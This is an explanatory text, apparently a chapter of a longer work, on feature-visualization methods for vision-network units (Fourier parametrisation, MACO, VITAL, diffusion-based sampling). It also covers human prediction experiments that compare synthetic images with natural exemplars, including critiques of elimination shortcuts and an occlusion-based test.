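Optimising an image to activate a unit, without constraints, produces fine, meaningless texture that the unit responds to very strongly. Choosing the step size carefully does not help. Long optimisation usually reveals some of what the unit detects, but the texture still dominates the image.

One reason is that images have so many pixels. Suppose the derivatives of a unit have an average size of 0.001, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation would barely be visible. But a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if the unit responds roughly linearly, its activation rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, rely on the same effect, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that the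 two are closely related.

They also point to strided convolutions and pooling, although they say that nobody fully understands the cause. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, the pixels along a row fall alternately under one and two positions of the filter. In two dimensions, a pixel falls under one, two or four positions, so backpropagation adds up more terms for some pixels than for their neighbours. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every step of the optimisation adds some of it to the image.

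Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, directly reduces fine texture but also weakens real edges, which many units respond to. *Feature Visualization* describes a combination of techniques that avoids most of this damage, and its images became the standard synthetic references in prediction tests.

### The channel objective

The first choice is whether to maximise the whole channel or a single neuron, which puts the pattern in one part of the image. Borowski and colleagues maximised the channel's spatial average, which they later asked people to predict.

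When the objective is the average activation over a 14 × 14 map, a single strong detection contributes only 1/196 of its value, so the easiest way to raise the average is to fill the image with copies of the pattern. A unit that responds to a single eye can therefore end up with a picture of dozens of eyes, and a viewer may mistake the repetition for a property of the unit rather than a result of the objective.

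### Random transformations

At each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before passing it to the network. It therefore maximises the average activation over many small changes *τ*:

x* = argmax E_τ[s_k(τ(x))]

The effect of fine texture depends on its exact alignment with the network's filters. For example, stripes one pixel wide excite a filter when the light pixels coincide with its positive weights, but suppress it when shifted one pixel sideways, so their effect cancels out over many random shifts. A shape 30 pixels wide hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so it keeps its effect.

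The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 optimization steps each. At every step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to five degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. These settings determine which patterns can appear in the final image. Rotations of up to five degrees, for example, are small enough to keep a vertical edge distinct from a horizontal one.

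### The Fourier parametrisation

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to the finest stripes. The optimisation can adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where *z* holds the adjustable numbers, one complex number for each wave, *F*⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, and *w* is a set of fixed scale factors that are larger for broad waves than for fine ones.

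For a single wave, let *c* = *wz* be its strength in the image. One step of gradient ascent changes *z* by *ηw* · ∂*s*/∂*c*, and therefore *c* by *ηw*² · ∂*s*/∂*c*. If *w* is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the broad wave grows 100 times as fast for the same derivative. With Adam, the optimiser that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used, the ratio is closer to 10, because Adam evens out the step sizes. Broad shapes therefore form before fine texture dominates.

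Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and so do the three colour channels of a pixel. The Fourier transform accounts for the correlation between pixels. To account for the correlation between colours, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured how the colours vary together in the training images and optimised in a colour space where they vary independently.

This change of coordinates affects which maximum the optimisation reaches and how quickly, but unlike a blur or a penalty, it leaves the objective and its maxima unchanged. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether it only speeds up the search. The activation kept rising however long they ran the optimisation, so the images had not converged, and a feature visualization made this way depends partly on how long the optimisation ran. However, the change of coordinates alone seemed to reduce the fine texture,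 even with all other constraints switched off.

### The diversity term

A single optimised image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. To get several different images for the same unit, the program optimises them together and penalises similarity between them. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

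G_ij = Σ a_i[x, y] · a_j[x, y]

It then adds to the objective

C = − Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images *a* and *b*

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices written out as lists of numbers. Suppose the layer has two channels. If one image activates only the first and another only the second, their matrices are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), the cosine is 0 and there is no penalty. If both images activate only the first channel, the cosine is 1, even if the pattern is on the left in one and on the right in the other, because the sum over positions discards location. The program can't satisfy the term by merely moving the pattern.

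For channel 9 of mixed5a, this gave several kinds of ball, and for channel 97 of mixed4a, it gave four different curved patterns. But pushing the images to differ can also add things the unit does not respond to, such as eyes, and may not divide a unit's responses as a person would. For example, the images for channel 9 do not neatly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls.

Borowski and colleagues used the diversity term whenever they needed more than one synthetic image. For one unit in layer mixed3a, natural photographs showed horizontal stripes at one end of the ranking and vertical stripes at the other, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. They suspected that the diversity term and settings not tuned to each layer had contributed. If synthetic references work badly for such a unit, an experimenter can't tell from the score alone whether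 the problem is synthetic images in general or the diversity term and settings used to make them.

### MACO

The Fourier method works best on older networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that isn't built mainly from convolutional layers. On average, the resulting images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. The scale factors slow the growth of fine waves but do not stop it, and in these networks the fine waves eventually dominate the image.

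Their method, MACO, imposes a fixed limit. Each wave has a magnitude *r*, which is its strength, and a phase *φ*, which is its position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of natural images and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E_τ[s_k(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))], with r = average of |F(x)| over natural images

Changing a wave's phase moves it sideways without making it stronger. Optimising only the phases still leaves plenty of freedom to shape the image, because an edge appears wherever waves of many widths line up, and people recognise objects mainly by phase. It also halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to balance a penalty against the activation.

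MACO needs only two transformations. At each step, it adds a little random noise and enlarges a random crop that covers about 25% of the image on average. Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps. They also averaged the pixel gradients over the run, much as SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of an image, and made the parts of the image with small average gradients transparent. This hides areas that the optimisation barely changed, which viewers might otherwise try to interpret.

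MACO images look more natural by several measures, all of which Fel and colleagues computed for class outputs. For example, the classifier VGG16 named the intended class for 90% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% of the Fourier images. In an experiment on a transformer, removing the crops and the noise made the images activate the class output more but look less natural. The average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the FID, which here measures distance from natural images, rose from 208 to 325.

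The fixed magnitudes also prevent MACO from showing some of the patterns that units respond to. Fel and colleagues accept that a network may respond to patterns outside the natural spectrum, and that an informative picture might have to contain them. The magnitudes also fix the total contrast of the image, so MACO cannot produce a uniform one. If a unit responds to clear blue sky, the image will still contain texture, and the viewer may think the unit responds to that too.

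MACO and the older recipe are both still used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise groups of neurons by maximising the sum of their activations. *SALVE* (2025) uses the older recipe, starting from noise with random transformations and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, but applies it to features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a layer's activations into a larger number of features that are rarely active together.

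### VITAL and the methods of 2026

MACO controls how much fine texture an image contains, but not how often a pattern repeats or whether the unit uses everything in the image. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses both problems by matching the distribution of the synthetic image's activations to that of real images, instead of maximising activation.

To visualize what a hidden unit responds to, the researchers cut the training photographs into patches, rank the patches by the unit's average activation and keep the top 50, each from a different photograph. They run these patches through the network. For each channel in several layers, they sort each patch's activation values from lowest to highest and average the sorted lists across the patches. A program then adjusts a synthetic image until its sorted values match those averages.

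Suppose a channel has four positions and its references average 0, 0, 1 and 5 after sorting. A synthetic image that repeats a pattern three times might give 5, 0, 5 and 5, which sort to 0, 5, 5 and 5. The mean squared difference is (0 + 25 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 10.25, so the optimisation removes the extra copies. An image with the values 1, 0, 5 and 0 matches perfectly, regardless of where the 5 occurs. Sorting therefore discourages repetition, but it also discards the arrangement of the parts. Görgün and colleagues report that local detail is lost as a result and that some images, such as one of a Persian cat, have an unrealistic structure.

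Sorting alone would also copy the background, because the grass under an animal activates many channels. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. In one example, a unit in a ResNet-50 detects ears. An earlier channel is active on the background, but this activity contributes little to the ear unit, so the weighting removes it. VITAL takes two to three minutes to generate an image for a hidden unit.

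The method's feature visualizations depend on natural exemplars. If all 50 patches show only one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to, the visualization will leave out the others, however it is optimised. Görgün and colleagues tried clustering 1,000 patches to separate the different responses of such units.

Researchers have also returned to learned image generators. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues had searched among the outputs of a generator network for images that activate a unit. The results look very realistic, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and steer it by the activation itself. They aim to sample images from

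q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image, *s*(*x*) is the activation, *β* sets how strongly activation counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, if 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4, then with *β* = 1 their shares of the sample become 43%, 32% and 26%. Strongly activating images become much more common, but moderately activating ones remain. A threshold of 3 would keep only the last group. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also criticise thresholds, because many of the images that pass may only just pass, and a small change in the threshold can change what a feature appears to mean. They tested their method on features from a sparse-autoencoder variant in the vision model DINOv3, not on convolutional channels.

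*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) aims for speed by avoiding a separate optimisation for each image. Its model, Vis-Lens, directly changes a compressed code for the image, which a diffusion model then turns into a picture. Zhao and Wang report stronger effects on activation and more realism than a recent competitor, both for artificial networks and for brain-scan data from human visual cortex. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends optimisation to the inside of diffusion models, where the older method needs changes to work. These methods don't remove the doubt about generators, because a generator that has learned that eyes come in pairs above a nose will probably include a nose in its picture for an eye unit.

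### Selecting natural exemplars

Finding exemplars takes no optimisation, and one pass through the dataset gives the activations of every channel.

1. Choose a dataset and prepare each image as the network expects. Borowski and colleagues took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, resized each to 256 × 256 pixels, cropped out the central 224 × 224 and normalised the values.
2. Run every image through the network and record the channel's spatial average.
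3. Rank the images by that number.
4. Take the images at the top as maximal exemplars and those at the bottom as minimal ones.
5. Divide them into references and queries so that no participant has to predict the response to a photograph they have already seen as a reference.

Step 5 needs some planning, because the result would depend heavily on ten photographs if every participant saw the same nine references and the same query. If the experimenter instead gave the top ten photographs to one participant and the next ten to another, the first would get clearer examples.

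Borowski and colleagues planned to give every batch a similar mix of more and less extreme images. A batch, which is what one participant sees for one unit in one condition, has nine references and one query from each end of the ranking. They wanted 20 batches, so they needed (9 + 1) × 20 = 200 images from each end. They divided each set of 200 by rank into ten bins of 20 and shuffled each bin. Every batch would then get one image from each bin, with the query coming from the most extreme bin.

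Each participant in the first experiment worked with the same units three times, once without references, once with natural references and once with synthetic ones. Participant *n* saw the queries from batch *n* in the first condition, batch *n* + 1 in the second and batch *n* + 2 in the third, so that no participant saw the same query twice.

After the experiments, the researchers found and disclosed a mistake in the code. The program should have put every 20th image in the list into the same batch, but it took every tenth. The table gives the positions in the list after shuffling.

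| Batch | Positions intended | Positions used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 21, 41, … 181 | 1, 11, 21, … 91 |
| 11 | 11, 31, 51, … 191 | 11, 21, 31, … 101 |
| 20 | 20, 40, 60, … 200 | 20, 30, 40, … 110 |

The experiments therefore used 110 different images from each end of the ranking instead of 200. The weakly activating query image still came from the 20 lowest-ranked images, but the strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110. This second image should have been among the most strongly activating images, but it generally activated the unit slightly less than the reference images beside it.

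The mistake seems to have done little damage. Rank 110 of 50,000 is still within the top 0.22%, and if the mistake affected difficulty at all, it probably made the task slightly harder. Batches ten apart, such as 1 and 11, shared nine of their ten images, so the results are based on less varied images than planned. But each participant saw three neighbouring batches, which have no positions in common, so the mistake did not turn any participant's reference images into query images. Counting the distinct images across all batches and comparing the number with the plan would have caught the mistake.

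A reference image and the query can be nearly identical even if they are separate files. A participant can then answer by matching them, without learning anything about the unit. An experimenter should look for near-duplicates in the dataset before assigning batches.

### The gap in activation strength

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, synthetic images almost always activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. Participants given synthetic references therefore see images that activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph in the dataset, but have to predict the unit's responses to photographs. Comparing synthetic with natural references also varies both the type of image and the strength of the activation.

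Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation reached the level of the natural exemplars. The resulting images looked no more natural than the fully optimised ones, had much less colour contrast and contained hardly any recognisable features. Using them would have meant comparing photographs with near-meaningless pictures, so they kept the fully optimised images for the experiment, despite their higher activations.

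An image that strongly activates a unit is not necessarily useful. A faint pattern with no recognisable subject can activate a unit as much as the photographs that activate it most in a set of 50,000.

The factor of ten does not hold for every network and method. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images for 90 hidden neurons in a ResNet-50 with the 50 ImageNet images that activated each neuron most. Their first measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random natural one. The second is the mean activation for the synthetic images minus the mean for the natural ones.

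| Method | AUC | Difference in mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Here the Fourier and MACO images usually activated units less strongly than the best photographs did, although both methods are designed to maximise activation and VITAL is not. This differs from Borowski and colleagues' result, perhaps because of the network, but the settings could also matter. Görgün and colleagues optimised the Fourier and MACO images on enlarged crops, so a pattern that was the right size in the crop may have been the wrong size in the whole image. Anyone who uses synthetic references should measure how strongly they activate the units being studied and report those activations beside those of the exemplars.

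### What each kind of image can convey

Exemplars show what a unit responds to, along with everything else in the photographs. Suppose a unit responds to eyes, and 90% of the strongly activating photographs also show a muzzle. If an experimenter draws nine at random, the chance that all nine show a muzzle is 0.9⁹, or 39%. In that case, the participant can't tell from the exemplars whether the unit responds to eyes or muzzles. More photographs help only if some show one without the other. Cropping each exemplar to the region that activates the unit removes much of the background, but eyes and muzzle are close together and may both remain in the crop.

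Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert proposed optimisation as the remedy. If a muzzle does not raise the unit's activation, the gradient gives no push towards it, so it should not appear in the image. This argument is strongest for weakly constrained images, which are also the hardest to interpret. Each added constraint makes the image easier to recognise but also adds content that did not come from the unit, such as tiled copies from the channel objective, stray eyes from the diversity term, or texture from MACO's fixed magnitudes. A learned generator can reintroduce the muzzle. The finished image does not show which parts the unit is responsible for, and Geirhos and colleagues have questioned whether feature visualizations are reliable at all.

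Exemplars and synthetic images also leave out different features. Exemplars can only show what the dataset contains, so the top nine for a unit that responds to a rare object may be misleading. Synthetic images do not have this limit, but each one shows an extreme of the unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues point out that a feature that produces only 70% of a unit's maximum activation may never appear in them. It may be missing from the top exemplars too, but an experimenter can look for it in images further down the ranking. There is no equally simple way to find it by optimisation, since stopping early gives an unreadable image rather than a picture of the weaker feature.

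Borowski and colleagues argue that explanations should mainly help people understand how units behave on natural inputs. In their experiments, natural exemplars helped participants more than synthetic images did. Preferring natural exemplars makes sense for tests with ordinary photographs, but they may not be more helpful when the experimenter covers an animal's eyes or muzzle, because a synthetic image that shows only eyes should then have the advantage.

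## Test one: choosing the image that activates the unit more

Borowski and colleagues compared natural exemplars with synthetic images by asking people which of two new photographs activates a unit more. They ran two laboratory experiments on InceptionV1, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. The exemplars were included only as a simple baseline, but they beat the synthetic images by a wide margin. Later experiments with more people and other networks gave the same ranking. It is less certain how well the scores measure people's understanding of the units, because participants can answer by matching photographs or by ruling out the wrong one.

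### A trial from screen to feedback

Suppose the trial concerns the invented unit that responds to eyes. With natural references, it goes like this:

1. Nine minimal references appear on the left of the screen (plates of food and empty fields) and nine maximal references on the right (dogs' faces). Between them are the two query photographs, a terrier and a bowl of noodles. One query always comes from near the top of the unit's ranking and the other from the bottom.
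2. The participant decides which query also activates the unit strongly. There is no time limit, but the computer records how long the decision takes.
3. Each query has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 next to it, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident". The participant clicks one of these six numbers, which both chooses an image and gives a confidence rating.
4. Black boxes mark the participant's answer, and then a green box marks the correct image.

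When synthetic references are used, they appear on both sides, but the queries are still photographs. Accuracy depends only on which image people choose, not on how confident they are.

The next trial usually concerns a different unit, so people learn more from the feedback about the task than about any particular unit. Lay participants in particular said the feedback helped them find new strategies. People reported looking for colours, edges, small objects, repeated patterns and the orientation of lines, and most changed their approach as they went along.

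Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much the references could help at best, so they took the queries from opposite ends of the ranking. A high score therefore shows that people can tell photographs at the two ends apart, but not that they could order two from the middle.

### Experiment I: synthetic, natural or no references

Ten people with experience of convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. The researchers tested 45 units. They drew 36 at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the nine Inception modules, and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret.

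Each participant judged every unit in all three conditions. The trials without references came at the beginning and the end. The synthetic and natural blocks came in between, and their order alternated from one participant to the next, so anything people remembered about a unit would have helped both conditions about equally.

Over 45 trials each, participants averaged 82 ± 4% correct with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural ones, where ± means two standard errors of the average across participants. Without references, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so nearly all the accuracy above 50% in the other two conditions must have come from the references.

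Participants gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural references, and were more often very confident in those answers. Their higher accuracy with natural references therefore did not come from taking longer. Inattention explains few of the mistakes, since participants missed only 2 of 180 catch trials, in which one query was a copy of a reference and the answer was obvious.

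### Experiment II: one reference or nine, with or without minimal ones

Some publications present a unit with a single synthetic image, others show several, and a few add images that suppress the unit. In Experiment II, Borowski and colleagues compared four layouts: one maximal reference image, one maximal and one minimal, nine maximal, and nine of each.

The researchers tested 80 units, 20 of which had appeared in Experiment I. They divided the units into four sets of 20 and rotated the sets among the layouts from one participant to the next, so that a set of easy units could not favour one layout. Each of the 23 participants completed 160 main trials, seeing every unit once with synthetic references and once with natural ones.

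Natural references gave higher accuracy in all four layouts. With a single maximal reference, participants were right in 73 ± 4% of trials when it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% when it was synthetic. (The second figure is from the results section of Borowski and colleagues' paper; the abstract gives 65 ± 5%.) With nine references of each kind, accuracy was 91 ± 3% for photographs and 72 ± 4% for synthetic images.

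People tended to do better when they saw more references and when minimal ones were included, although not every difference was statistically significant. Going from the smallest layout to the largest added 18 percentage points with photographs but only 8 with synthetic images, possibly because photographs vary more. A person who sees nine photographs of dogs against different backgrounds can tell that the background doesn't matter, whereas nine synthetic images of the same unit may all repeat much the same pattern.

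The diversity term cannot be the only reason synthetic references did worse. In the layout with a single reference, Borowski and colleagues made the synthetic image without this term, and accuracy was still nine points lower than with a single photograph. The term may have contributed to the larger gap with nine references, though.

With the same layout as in Experiment I, accuracy with natural references hardly changed, but accuracy with synthetic ones was ten points lower. The hand-picked units in Experiment I cannot explain the whole drop, because even if participants had made no mistakes on those nine units, they would have had to average 77.5% on the other 36 to reach 82% overall. Differences between the two samples of units are a plausible cause. The ± figures do not capture this because they measure how much participants differ, not how much the result would change with other units.

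### Experts and lay people

Experiment II had 10 expert participants, who knew at least how convolutional networks work, and 13 lay participants. Before the experiment, the first author explained the task to everyone in person, using simpler terms for the lay participants.

Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (F(1, 21) = 0.6, p = .44). They also found no sign that the advantage of natural references depended on expertise (F(1, 21) = 0.4, p = .53). The same analysis showed a very clear difference between natural and synthetic references (F(1, 21) = 230.2, p < .001).

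The groups were so small that a modest difference between experts and lay people could have gone unnoticed. But a finer breakdown showed no consistent effect of expertise. Accuracy with synthetic references fell as people's experience with feature visualization increased in Experiment I, but rose in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups had only one member, so both trends may be due to chance. Researchers with a background in computational neuroscience, who often work with images that strongly excite animal neurons, did about as well as those from computer vision and machine learning.

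This is useful to anyone planning such a test, since lay participants are much easier to find. It also makes sense, because participants have to notice what a set of pictures has in common, and knowing how backpropagation works does not help with that.

### How intuitive the synthetic images seemed

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how well the synthetic images explained the photographs that activate the same unit. Participants saw both sets of images and answered on a slider that ran from −100 ("not intuitive") to +100 ("intuitive"). The three units came from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which presents units that are easy to interpret, so the choice should have favoured the synthetic images.

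The ratings varied greatly between people, and the averages were close to neutral. Participants in Experiment II gave ratings again at the end, after many trials with feedback. The average rose significantly for only one of the three units, channel 504 of mixed4b, and the increase was small.

In conversation afterwards, participants said some synthetic images were intuitive while others matched no concept they could understand. A few found the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their gut feeling about them was more reliable than further thought.

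Accuracy with synthetic references was well above 50% in both experiments, so people can evidently use images they do not find intuitive. The ratings and accuracy scores come from different units, so they cannot be compared unit by unit. Even so, a survey of how much people like an explanation would have been a poor substitute for the prediction test.

### The result online and in other networks

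In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They used a power analysis to choose the number of participants, and tested 130 people with synthetic references and another 130 with natural ones. Each person completed nine main trials, one for each Inception module, all with units from the 3 × 3 branch. The session took less than four minutes on average.

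Accuracy was 65 ± 3% with synthetic references and 84 ± 3% with natural ones. The table shows these results alongside the laboratory results.

| Experiment | References per trial | Participants | Units | Synthetic | Natural | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 10 | 45 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | 10 |
| Experiment II | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 23 | 80 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | 19 |
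| Experiment II | 1 maximal | 23 | 80 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | 9 |
| Online replication | As in Experiment I | 130 per condition | 9 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% | 19 |

Both scores were lower online than in Experiment I. This is not surprising, because online participants had far fewer trials to learn the task, and nobody explained it to them in person. With synthetic references, they also answered faster than the laboratory participants and seemed more confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

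For units of this type, the gap in accuracy was 2.1 times as large online as in the laboratory. When Zimmermann and colleagues used odds (the number of correct answers for every wrong one) instead of accuracy, the gap was only 1.35 times as large. The same difference in accuracy changes the odds more when scores are high. For example, going from 60% to 65% raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.9, but going from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19. Much of the apparent increase in the gap therefore comes from the laboratory scores being close to 100%.

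For each of the ten laboratory participants, thirteen online participants saw the same main trials. The replication is therefore strong evidence that the result does not depend on the people tested in the laboratory or on the darkened room, but weaker evidence that it holds for other units and images.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the same format to nine networks and 767 units, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online participants. They adjusted the length of the optimisation and the strength of the diversity term for each network, instead of using settings developed for InceptionV1. This partly answers the complaint that the earlier synthetic images had been made with untuned settings.

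Natural references still gave higher accuracy in every network tested with both kinds of reference. The two vision transformers were tested only with natural references because the researchers knew of no generally accepted way to make synthetic ones. One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which should reduce the meaningless fine texture in its synthetic images. Participants did significantly better with those images than with synthetic images from an ordinary ResNet-50, but natural references were still far more helpful.

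### Photographs as references for photographs

One objection is that natural references have an unfair advantage. The references and the queries are both photographs from the same extremes of the same dataset, so participants can compare them directly. With synthetic references, participants first have to work out how a strange pattern would look in a photograph.

Borowski and colleagues give two replies. First, explanations are mainly supposed to help people understand what units do with natural inputs, so photographs are the right test. Second, advocates of feature visualization say it benefits from not relying on natural photographs, because the synthetic images should then isolate exactly what a unit responds to. If the synthetic images conveyed this more precisely, participants should have been able to apply what they learned to photographs.

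The first reply is convincing for anyone who wants to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs. If photographs are easier to use for this, that is a legitimate advantage. But the reply does not show that natural exemplars give people a better idea of what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues themselves say on the project's web page that the question comes down to which query is more similar to the maximal references.

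Images can look similar because they share features that have no effect on the unit. For the eye unit, a strongly activating query will probably share muzzles, fur and perhaps lawns with the natural references, and a participant can choose correctly by matching any of these. A synthetic image that shows only eyes gives the participant just one feature to match, even though it represents the unit more accurately. The second reply does not account for this, because participants score no higher for knowing that muzzles are irrelevant.

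In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues found some evidence against this criticism. If participants had simply matched categories, the references would often have shared the query's ImageNet label. The researchers checked 18 of the units from Experiment I, though with a different set of photographs, and found little overlap in labels. But ImageNet has more than a hundred labels for dog breeds, so a terrier and nine other dogs can all have different labels and still look like an obvious match.

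Natural exemplars do help people more when they have to pick out the photograph that strongly activates a unit, and the objection doesn't change that. But it undermines a broader reading of the result, because we don't know how much of the gap of 9 to 19 points comes from a better understanding of the unit and how much from incidental similarities.

An experimenter could learn more by also using synthetic images as queries. If synthetic references gave higher accuracy on those queries, the match between reference type and query type would clearly matter. The experimenter could also pair photographs that differ in the suspected feature but share the things that usually appear with it, such as a sleeping dog and a dog with open eyes. Less extreme queries are also informative. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance "breaks down dramatically" as the task gets harder, so even natural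 exemplars give people only a rough idea of most units.

### Answering by elimination

Minimal references allow another shortcut. A participant can reject the query that resembles them and choose the other one without knowing what excites the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* gives an example in which the minimal references make it easy to see that the unit does not detect corn. It is much harder to name what the maximal references have in common, but a participant can still answer correctly by rejecting a picture of corn.

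Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments described choosing by elimination. A few said the choice was trivial once they had recognised the weakly activating query. The researchers ran Experiment II with and without minimal references partly because of these comments. The mistake in their code may also have made elimination slightly easier, because it made only the strongly activating query less extreme.

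*Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured this effect for two of the networks from the 2023 study, in a control experiment that replaced the maximal references with uninformative photographs. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants), both significantly above 50%.

These figures may understate how well people can choose by elimination. Participants believed that the uninformative photographs showed what the unit responds to, and some may have chosen the wrong query because it happened to resemble one of them. A trial with only minimal references would avoid this problem.

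But elimination cannot explain everything. With a single maximal reference and no minimal ones, participants in Experiment II still scored 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. They must have learned something from the maximal references, and photographs helped them more than synthetic images even without minimal references.

Elimination makes it harder to compare networks, because it helps participants more with some networks than with others. In 2023, participants scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares each score with that network's baseline from the control experiment and concludes that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23.

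This reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Subtraction ignores the fact that a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. One can instead divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 0.575 for ResNet-50

(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569 for ViT-B/32

The two networks are practically equal by this measure. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between networks in the original scores, but not to conclude that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

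People who choose by elimination can still have learned something true about the unit. For example, some units are excited by horizontal stripes and suppressed by vertical ones, and a person may have learned only about the vertical stripes. The score doesn't distinguish this person from one who knows what excites the unit. An experimenter who is mainly interested in what excites a unit can leave out the minimal references and accept lower scores. One who keeps them should add a condition with only minimal references and report its accuracy next to the main result.

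### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the choice between two images with two other tasks. In the first, participants click where they think a feature is present in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence. Participants can't rule out a wrong image in either task. The paper studies sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers rather than convolutional channels, but both tasks would also work for a channel.

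The score for a click depends on an occlusion-based heat map of the photograph, made with the RISE method. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value below the map's average. The score is then

s = 0.5 · p / m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise

If 70% of the pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel that has a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. The paper treats 0.5 as the chance level, but 0.5 is only the score for clicking a pixel of average value. Somebody who clicked at random would average 0.75 − *m*/2, where *m* is the fraction of pixels below the average, so the score from guessing varies between features. It is 0.40 in this example and would be lower still for a map with one small bright spot.

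The median score ranged from 71% for the network DINOv2 to 86% for an ordinary supervised transformer. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, at 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though its median score was the lowest. The online participants with synthetic references similarly had little reason for their confidence.

Clicking can expose mistakes that choosing between a terrier and a bowl of noodles cannot. A participant who thinks the eye unit responds to dogs' faces may click on the muzzle and get a low score. However, the score depends on the accuracy of the heat map, which has the usual problems of maps made by covering parts of an image. Scores based on a different type of map ranked the networks in broadly the same order.

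A program scores each description by comparing it with crops from the photographs that activate the feature most, so "a dog's face" could score well for an eye unit if the crops include most of the face. Because participants always saw a MACO image, nine natural exemplars and their heat maps together, the results don't show which of these helped them.

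## Test two: predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Someone who picks the terrier over the bowl of noodles may only have matched fur, a muzzle or a lawn. Zimmermann and colleagues removed these clues by making both queries from the same photograph and covering a different part of each copy. The copies share the dog, the lawn and the lighting, so participants have to judge which part of the photograph matters to the unit. People found this hard even with reference images, which raised accuracy only from 60% to 66 or 67% in the 2021 experiment. The kind of reference image made almost no difference.

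### Two copies of one photograph

To make the queries for a unit, the researchers took one of the photographs that activate it most strongly and covered part of it with a 90 × 90 pixel patch, making a copy for every possible position of the patch. They kept the copies with the lowest and highest activation. The participant sees nine maximal references on the left and, on the right, the uncovered photograph above the two copies. The participant picks the copy they think activates the "machine" more strongly and, as in test one, rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

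In the invented terrier example, the two extremes might be the copy with the eyes covered (1.1) and the copy with the collar covered (3.5). The copy with the collar covered would then be the correct answer.

The researchers reason that anyone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how an intervention will change it. In this test, the experimenter changes the photograph and observes the effect on the network's response. The test is a simplified form of counterfactual simulation because participants choose between two given changes instead of proposing their own. It is also harder to answer by elimination, since there are no minimal references and both copies show the same scene.

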